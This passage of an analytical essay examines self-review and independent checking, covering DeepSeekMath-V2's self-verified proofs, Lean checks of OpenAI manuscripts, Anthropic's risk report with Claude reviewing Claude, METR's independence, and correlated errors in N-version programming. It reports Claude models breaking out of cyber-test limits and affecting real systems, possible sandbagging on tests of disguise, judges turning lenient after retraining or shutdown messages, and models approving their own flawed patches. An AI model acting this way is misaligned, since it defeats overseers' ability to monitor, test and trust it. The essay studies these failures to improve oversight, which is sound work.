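5. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds, automatic scoring completely replaced human scoring of the proofs. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic scores agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but they don't say how often the two differed.

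Repeated checking works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If it detects a certain flaw only 5% of the time, the chance that it misses the flaw in all 64 checks is 0.95^64, or about 4%. But if it never detects that kind of flaw, 64 checks are no better than one, and under the fourth rule the flawed proof becomes a training example of a correct proof.

Song and colleagues' experiments suggest another limit. When they repeatedly trained Qwen1.5 models on answers the models had approved themselves, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models' answers also became less varied, possibly because the models rejected right answers that were unusual. DeepSeek began with experts' scores and spent much more computation on checking, which may make the gap last longer, but two rounds without people are too few to tell.

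### Olympiad results and who judged them

For the hardest contests, the finished model did all the writing and checking itself. It wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs using the faults it had found, and repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds.

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the best human score was 90. It also solved four of the six problems from China's 2024 national olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth.

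Mathematical experts graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on DeepSeek's verifier. But Shao and colleagues don't name the experts or say whether they worked for DeepSeek.

The contests are good evidence that a model can learn to judge its own proofs. According to the paper, the proofs for the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real faults in its work. But the model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in the three contests, leaving only four where it could have approved a bad proof, so the rate of false approvals, which matters most for certification, is largely unknown. The paper also has no contest results for a writer trained without the self-assessment reward, so it's unclear how much that reward contributed.

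Some of the other results are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's verifier graded them. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems chosen by DeepSeek, but it was the only one of the three trained to score well with that kind of grader. In another test, the model picked what it judged to be the best of its 32 attempts at each problem, and the verifier scored those picks well above the average attempt. This shows that the model can predict the verifier's scores, which is useful only to the extent that the verifier is right.

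### Training with an answer key

Other teams have trained models to correct themselves on questions with known answers. In 2024 Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced SCoRe, in which a model answers a question twice with no feedback in between. The reward depends on whether the answers are correct, with a bonus for fixing a wrong first answer and a penalty for changing a right one to a wrong one. Before this training, a second attempt at competition math lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, the second attempt raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%.

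Self-rewarding correction, which Wei Xiong and colleagues proposed in 2025, is closer to DeepSeek's method. The model answers, judges its own answer, and tries again if it finds the answer wrong. The researchers used an answer key to select training examples in which the model had judged correctly.

Grading against an answer key can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but a writer and checker that make the same mistake get no reward for agreeing. DeepSeek gave up that protection to train on proofs.

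### The October 2026 manuscripts

AI has since moved from contest problems to research. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI announced new results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, releasing 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Experts would need a very long time to read them all, and OpenAI had acknowledged that February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that it is hard to establish without expert review whether research-level proofs are correct.

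Some of the manuscripts in the release came with code for Lean, a proof checker that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language against fixed rules of logic. Lean doesn't share the tendencies of the model that wrote the proof, so it provides external feedback even if the same model also wrote the Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% had a complete Lean proof.

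Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript. Xena gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it in Lean, but a more dangerous mistake would make the statement easier to prove than the real theorem.

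Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the manuscript's main result. One manuscript contains the model's proposed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. Its Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the proof of the conjecture itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main result.

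Comparing the two statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, though some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically made this comparison for the whole release, but according to Xena there was no reason to expect failures. So when a manuscript has complete Lean code, people need to review the statement and its definitions but not the proof.

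The manuscripts without Lean code still depend on someone reading the argument. OpenAI withdrew three of them the day after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Any checks OpenAI made before the release had missed it. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

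None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, but all three were withdrawn because of the same error, so they are poor evidence of how much more reliable the other manuscripts are. The better reason to trust a complete Lean proof is that Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

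## AI developers assessing their own models

Lean can confirm a proof, but no comparable tool can confirm that a model is safe to use. Each developer largely decides whether its own models are safe. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) explained in 186 pages why the company thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report comes close to certifying the models, because people outside the company have little else to rely on.

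Anthropic has a stake in the result of the assessment because it sells the models. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Anthropic also used its models to help make the assessment.

### What Anthropic concluded

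The report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model that the company uses only internally. One part deals with misalignment, which roughly means that a model acts on aims its developer would reject. Anthropic considered eight ways this could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control.

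Anthropic rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument in detail. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies three things:

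expected harm = chance of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic mostly describes the risks of its own models in words like "low" and "very unlikely", and Mowshowitz points out that nobody has strictly defined the difference between "low" and "very low".

Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are bad at hiding what they do. If that is wrong, several estimates are wrong too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of being misaligned and that safeguards would fail to prevent 10% of the harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1% of the full catastrophe. But if the model can hide its actions, its clean record is weaker evidence that it is aligned, and monitoring is less likely to stop it. If those two figures rise to 10% and 90% as a result, the expected harm is 9%, or 90 times as much.

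Anthropic's evidence is that the models do poorly on tests of skills such as disguising their actions. Mowshowitz objects that a model good at disguising its actions might also notice that it was being tested and deliberately do worse. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the limitations of its report.

Anthropic also writes the standards it applies. Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons of these kinds. The new version covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web reports that, by Anthropic's account, its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be better, and Mowshowitz considers it a reasonable main scenario. But a company that can redefine the threshold as its models approach it has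 more freedom than an auditor, who has to apply someone else's accounting rules.

### Claude's part in assessing Claude

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the software that tested it and to analyze the results. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own evaluation. Anthropic's system cards also describe automated audits in which one Claude model plays the user in test conversations and another scores the results.

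Claude now writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its products and internal systems. Claude Opus 4.8 reviews proposed changes, and Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of this reviewing. A Mythos model also rates training tasks on whether they would teach a model to seek power.

Anthropic relied on Claude again when it discovered that its filters against biological weapons had been off for some users for eleven months. These users were about 50,000 contractors who chatted with the models to produce feedback for training, in 133 million exchanges. Claude Sonnet 5 searched everything they had written and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and people deliberately testing the models' defenses had produced all but 62 of the rest. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

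That is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed very little, which reading the flagged conversations can't show. Reading a random sample of the rest would not help much either. If 100 of the 133 million exchanges were harmful, a sample of 10,000 would have less than a 1% chance of including even one. A better check would be to plant harmful conversations in the data and count how many the model flagged.

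In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had found them by having an AI agent search about 141,000 records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August only because they were collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and they then found a fourth incident. A wider scan of 481 million records, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, found no others as severe. The original search seems to have failed because it left out relevant tests, not because Claude was lenient toward Claude.

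Anthropic also used Claude to review the risk report itself. It gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. It opened with a statement of the model's conflict of interest ("I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models") and called the section candid and largely faithful.

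It also made three criticisms. The first was that one passage was more reassuring than the evidence justified. The second was that a system for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed, letting in some test material. The third was that Anthropic had completely removed an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less specific version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but said it had lacked time to address the first two in more detail.

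This critique was useful because people at Anthropic could check each complaint against the records whether or not they trusted Mythos 5. The model's general approval of the report is much less useful, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve a report that called it safe. Anyone reassured by the approval is already assuming that the model is trustworthy.

Even a well-meaning model may overlook faults it shares with the model it examines. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues with "activation oracles", models trained to explain what is happening inside another model. They built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle caught the other's fixation but was worse at detecting the one it had inherited. The same pattern appeared in 20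 models trained to keep a secret word. The researchers planted these quirks, so the result may not carry over to faults that arise naturally, but it is still a good reason not to rely only on Claude to examine Claude models.

### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the reasoning

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion of the misalignment rating in October. The reviewers called it "relatively lightweight". They had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

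METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

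METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the models are becoming more capable. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If Anthropic would probably have rated the risk "low" either way, its rating is weak evidence that the risk is low.

Something similar had happened in the spring. In its February report, Anthropic argued, partly from a survey of its staff, that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

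METR had much better access for its next review. The August report also covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning, and plans to have stronger security and oversight in place by then. It reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already passed the warning point. This disagreement matters more than the one about reasoning, because it affects whether Anthropic should already have the stronger security and oversight in place.

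Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal.

### How independent is METR?

METR did not build Anthropic's models, but it might not pass the independence tests that apply to auditors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. About two weeks after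 leaving Anthropic, Benton announced that he would soon join METR. His knowledge of the company will be valuable there, but auditing rules restrict such moves.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with the companies affected its process and some of its judgment calls. But METR has repeatedly published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. This is some evidence that it is willing to criticize, though the public might never have seen a harsher review that a company had vetoed.

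Cotra (2026), who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify, and that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the companies, and notice if a company had picked a friendly evaluator. But publishing evidence can't help much when a company removes most of the important parts.

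### Who may certify what

Like the EU's rules for toasters and medical devices, its AI Act lets companies assess some products themselves and requires an outside body for others. Companies that make AI for sensitive uses, such as hiring or grading students, may assess their own systems in a procedure called internal control. For biometric systems, such as those that recognize faces, a company may do this only if it has followed official technical standards, and otherwise needs an outside body. AI that is part of a medical device or another regulated product goes through that product's usual approval. The Act as passed in 2024 applied the rules for sensitive uses from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months.

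General-purpose models like Claude need no certificate. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluators in addition to the company's own tests. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The developer makes the first judgment on whether either exception applies.

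California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. Anthropic has filed to sell its shares to the public, so an independent auditor has to examine its accounts, but neither state requires one to examine its risk report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can demand an outside review of the report but has not done so, according to The Next Web.

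In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and called on other developers to do the same. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

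David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage, for example through rules that only its richest companies can afford to follow. There is some basis for suspicion. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked bill, drafted by Anthropic, that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. But the November plan would also restrict Anthropic, and a self-interested proposal can still be a good one. The plan would be most open to capture if developers could choose and dismiss their evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat could.

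### The case for letting developers judge

Developers have much better access to their models than anyone else. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully test Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because it refused some of their questions or passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic could test the model without these safeguards. Its staff also know how they trained it, and few outsiders have comparable skills.

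Outside review is also slow. METR published its two reviews of the August report more than three months after the date the report covers. Developers sometimes reach conclusions that cost them money. After testing Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, Anthropic decided not to make it generally available because its abilities had increased so much.

These are good reasons for developers to test their models, as Boeing's engineers have to test their aircraft, but weaker reasons for letting the developer's verdict be final. Outsiders lack access mostly because developers don't grant it. If they worked inside the company, they could also follow a model's development as it happens, which would save time. The shortage of skilled evaluators is harder to fix, and hiring them from the developers brings back the problem of social ties.

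Outsiders have also found problems that developers had not. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos 5's hacking skills, the model went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute reported this ten days before Anthropic released its risk report. Anthropic published its own analysis only in October, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

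## Bias from a stake or shared blind spots: what the cases have in common and where they differ

Anthropic's assessment of its own models combines a stake with a possible shared blind spot. Many of the earlier cases also combine the two problems, which makes it hard to tell how much damage each one does.

| Case | Stake | Prior involvement | Shared knowledge or habits | Outside check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
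| Judge hearing an appeal from his own ruling | Perhaps his reputation | Yes | Yes | The rest of the panel | A judge who took no part |
| Andersen auditing Enron | Large fees | Yes, it advised on the deals | Yes, within the firm | Little before the collapse | A ban on selling certain services to audit clients |
| Pollution auditors in Gujarat | Plants chose and paid them | No | No sign of it | Repeat measurements, under the new system | Random assignment, central payment and rechecks |
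| Boeing's reviewers and MCAS | Pressure from their employer | Their company designed it | Yes, and partly with the FAA too | The FAA, which lacked key facts | FAA approval of reviewers, compulsory disclosure |
| Students proofreading their own text | Hardly any | Yes | Yes | A dictionary, for spelling | A two-week wait or another reader |
| Model approving its own patch in the same conversation | None known | Yes, and the text shows it | Yes, the same weights | Tests, if they exist | A new session or a different model |
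| DeepSeekMath-V2 judging its own proofs | A reward during training | Yes | Yes, with its verifier | Experts, later replaced by automatic scoring | A reward for accurate self-assessment |
| Anthropic rating the risk from Claude | Sales | Yes | Yes, where Claude assesses Claude | METR, with limited access | Voluntary outside review |

Either a stake or shared blind spots alone can spoil a review. The auditors in Gujarat, who come closest to having only a stake, let errors through, and so did the proofreading students, who come closest to having no stake.

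Most of the remedies change who does the review. This addresses bias from a stake as long as the new reviewer doesn't have one too, but it addresses a blind spot only if the new reviewer knows something the author doesn't, which none of these rules requires.

DeepSeek instead kept rewarding the writer but changed what earned the reward, as the bonus for accurate readings did in Gujarat. Both rewards depended on a good estimate of the right answer from another source.

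### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

The best-known evidence that errors can coincide even when nobody has a stake in the result comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output, so the versions check one another. If two programs each fail once in a thousand cases, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail on the same case only once in a million.

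In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether failures in separately written programs are unrelated. Students at one university in Virginia and one in California wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

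The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. From the individual failure rates, one can work out how often programs should fail together by chance:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

For a million cases, this comes to about 126 joint failures. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

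The students in this experiment weren't judging each other's work, and none could gain by repeating another's mistake. Having the same teachers doesn't explain the result either, because the common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem seem to have been hard for everyone. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

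The students wrote programs, though, and didn't review them. Someone who would forget the second angle in her own program might still notice that it was missing from another person's. The experiment is therefore better evidence about comparing two answers than about reading one critically.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the study. They said it measured a casual classroom process, that the programs were small and poorly tested, and that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which identical faults were rare.

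In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed in only 0.07% of cases on average, a better record than UCLA had published for any of its own. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, in addition to any testing the students had done. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but, as far as its papers showed, had never tested whether programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Counting identical faults doesn't settle this, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA study of 20 other programs, whose team included one of the critics, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

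The reply is convincing on the narrow point, and Knight and Leveson claimed little more. They said that their result applied to one small program and that several versions might still be more reliable than one. They objected to calculating reliability as if the versions' failures were unrelated. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment could justify that assumption for the most critical software. The FAA's standard for critical aircraft systems works out to about one failure in a billion hours, or more than 100,000 years.

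Programs written by AI coding agents also fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents running 23 models and writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. At least two of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected by chance. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Several of the agents made this mistake, and it appeared in all three languages.

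Taking the majority output of three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The drop was this large partly because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting is good at removing a mistake that only one program makes, but it can't remove one that two of the three share, and the worst trios still failed in 419 cases.

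### How an error survives a review

A simple formula shows how a stake and a blind spot combine. An error gets past a review if the reviewer can't see it, overlooks it, or finds it and doesn't report it:

chance that an error survives = 1 − (1 − s) × d × (1 − b)

Here s is the share of errors that neither the author nor the reviewer can see, d is the share of the remaining errors that the reviewer detects, and b is the chance that she leaves a detected error out of her report. A shared blind spot raises s, and a stake raises b.

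Suppose s is 0.3, d is 0.8 and b is 0.25. Out of 100 errors, 30 are hidden from both author and reviewer. The reviewer detects 80% of the other 70, which is 56, but keeps quiet about a quarter of those. She reports 42, and 58 remain. These values are illustrative, and the table shows how the results change with different ones.

| Reviewer | s | d | b | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 58% |
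| Same training, no stake | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 | 44% |
| Different training, same stake | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 46% |
| Different training, no stake | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 28% |
| Different training, no stake, less able | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 55% |

A reviewer catches 14 more errors in every 100 when the stake is removed, 12 more when the training is changed, and 30 more when both are done. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the two because a reviewer who can see more errors also has more to report. So it can be a mistake to give up on one remedy because the other brought a disappointing improvement.

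The last row shows that a reviewer's lower ability can easily cancel the benefit of her independence. The outsider has no stake and few shared blind spots, but she does only slightly better than the author. She would do worse than the author if she detected fewer than about 47% of the errors she could see.

The formula leaves out regressions, which can determine whether a review helps. Codex, for example, fixed three of Claude's programs but broke 13. The formula also assumes that somebody repairs every error the reviewer reports. At Bashi AI, an engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a figure, but nobody fixed it.

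Treating d and b as separate is a more basic problem, because a stake can also lower d. The volunteer auditors who slanted their valuations seem to have believed them, so they probably weren't concealing errors they had found. Their stake made them worse at finding errors. Anyone who sees only the final report can't tell an overlooked error from a concealed one.

Researchers can look for the difference in a language model's activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes on a model's activations while it added three-digit numbers. Some probes recovered the correct sum even when the model gave a wrong one, and others predicted whether its answer was right with more than 90% accuracy. In an example from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a model used 30 for the number of days in a week and rated its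 confidence at five out of five. A probe gave the same working an error score of 0.93 out of 1.

The probe was trained on examples with known answers, so it may pick up information that the model never uses when it writes. The paper calls the signal diagnostic, not causal. If that is right, the model is not deliberately withholding these errors. A model with nothing to gain can still fail to report an error that someone else could detect from its activations.

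### From the human rules to language models

Someone who wants to ban self-review by language models, on the grounds that people already restrict it among themselves, needs four premises:

1. Models miss errors when they review their own work.
2. They miss them for much the same reasons that people do.
3. Separating the reviewer from the author removes those reasons.
4. The benefit of separation exceeds its cost.

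There is plenty of evidence that models miss their own errors. GPT-5 missed 38% of the test failures in its own code and about 2% of those in unrelated models' code. But every reviewer misses errors, so the argument against self-review depends on the author missing more than the best available alternative reviewer. That isn't always true. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of its wrong solutions to logic puzzles without breaking any correct ones, and Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failing programs. The premise is much more likely to hold for work that is hard to check than for work in general, and that is also the work for which people most need an approval they can rely on.

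The human and model cases are most alike when the problem is a blind spot. A student who doesn't know that the angle can be 0 or 180 degrees will leave out one of those values both when she writes the program and when she checks it. A model that confuses two kinds of circle has the same problem. Three small models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of errors they had previously missed, even when the errors appeared to be someone else's.

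It is much less clear that a model has anything like a stake. The nearest thing to a test is *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), in which three models judged 1,520 fixed answers as safe or unsafe, sometimes after a message about what the scores would be used for. One message said that low-scoring models would be retrained, another that they would be shut down, and a third that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. The judges mostly became more lenient. In the most extreme result, the share of borderline answers that a DeepSeek model called unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. A keyword search of that model's reasoning found no mention of the consequences.

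That looks like leniency toward a fellow model, but there are other explanations. The extreme result came from the message about release, which ought to make a careful judge stricter. The comparison group got no extra message, so any serious message might have had the same effect. Most of the shifts were also much smaller, and on a second set of harmful requests one judge became slightly stricter about borderline answers after two of the three messages. The judge's own future was never at stake. The study shows that mentioning consequences can change a verdict, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that the judges had any preference about the outcome.

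The most serious objection to the second premise is that some of the bias in models fits neither human explanation. When a model approves a bad patch in its own turn but rejects the same patch in a new session, it doesn't have a blind spot, because it was able to see the fault. It also has nothing obvious to gain. Khullar and colleagues compare this to people's commitment to what they have already done. They add that the result looks like a model colluding with itself, although the models are very unlikely to be scheming. The cause may just be a habit from training. The comparison with human commitment is limited, because people can't shed a commitment by starting a new session.

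This probably doesn't defeat the argument, because not all of the human rules depend on a stake. The ban on judges hearing appeals from their own rulings applies to models better than the rule about owning shares does. But the cause of the bias still matters for choosing a remedy.

A new session removes the signs of authorship but does little about blind spots. Song compared pairs of reviews by measuring what share of the problems reported by either review appeared in both. Two new sessions with Claude overlapped by 52%. A new session and a review in the original conversation overlapped by 60%, so starting afresh didn't noticeably change what Claude found. Reviews by different models overlapped less, by 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of that difference may only mean that the models found different numbers of problems.

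Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a different model may not be different enough from the one it reviews. This is the best reason to doubt that separation removes the cause. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for their higher accuracy. Harder questions made the errors only slightly more similar, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. In the formula, replacing one strong model with another may lower s only a little, and by less as models improve. The FAA and Boeing similarly shared a mistake about the four-second reaction time.

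Whether a separate reviewer is worth paying for depends mostly on how much an escaped error costs. Suppose ten in every 100 patches contain an error, and a separate reviewer lowers the share of errors that escape from 58% to 44%. That catches 1.4 more errors per 100 patches. If the reviewer adds $0.20 per patch, or $20 per 100 patches, it saves money when an escaped error costs more than about $14. A typo in a hobbyist's game may cost less than that, but a fault in a payment system will cost far more.

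Self-review also takes money and time. When Xiang and colleagues had Claude review its own programs, the cost per problem rose from $0.23 to $0.39 and the time from 86 to 136 seconds, but the same number of programs passed. Someone who objects to the price of a separate reviewer should therefore compare it with the price of self-review, which may achieve nothing.

The strongest objection to the last premise is that a different model may introduce more errors than it fixes, in which case it isn't worth using at any price. A rule that always required a different model would sometimes require one like this. Courts can use a fixed rule because another judge is usually about as competent as the first, but we can't assume that two language models are similarly matched.

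Courts need a fixed rule partly because nobody can measure how biased a particular judge is. When tests can show which patches are bad, a software company can measure how many of its model's bad patches the model itself approves, and then choose the reviewer that does best. Where no such test exists, the company has to guess and may favor the cheapest option, so the courts' reason for a fixed rule applies to models as well.

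### Telling the explanations apart

One way to distinguish the two causes is to change who benefits from the verdict while keeping the work the same. If a stake causes the bias, the verdict should shift toward whatever benefits the reviewer, but if the reviewer can't see the error, the verdict should stay the same. Gupta and colleagues' experiment would be more informative if it also included an equally solemn message unrelated to anyone's interests and a message in which the judge faces the consequences.

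Researchers can also change who appears to have written the text, as Tsui and others did. If a model still misses an error in a new session, and a model with different training catches it, a blind spot is the more likely explanation. The test has to use errors the model made itself, not planted ones.

The kinds of error that get through also help distinguish bias from a blind spot. A biased reviewer should be most lenient where there is room for argument, as with the discount rate in a patent valuation, and should let through many kinds of error. A shared blind spot should produce the same mistake repeatedly, like the wrong circle. Gorbett and colleagues found that such errors may leave traces in models' activations even when two models agree. A detector trained on those activations to pick out false claims that both models had accepted scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. It scored only 0.64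 to 0.66 on unfamiliar kinds of claims, so it can't yet replace checking against a known answer.

To find errors that a reviewer sees but doesn't report, one could give a model the same patch in two separate sessions. It would list every fault in one session, without having to make a decision, and approve or reject the patch with reasons in the other. If it regularly lists a serious fault in the first session but omits it in the second, it can detect the fault. Both sessions would need to be repeated many times because a model's answers vary between runs.

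When the same experiments are run on people, a fair test has to remove the stake before the reviewer first looks at the work. By the time the volunteer auditors were offered money for accuracy, the role they were playing had already shaped what they believed.
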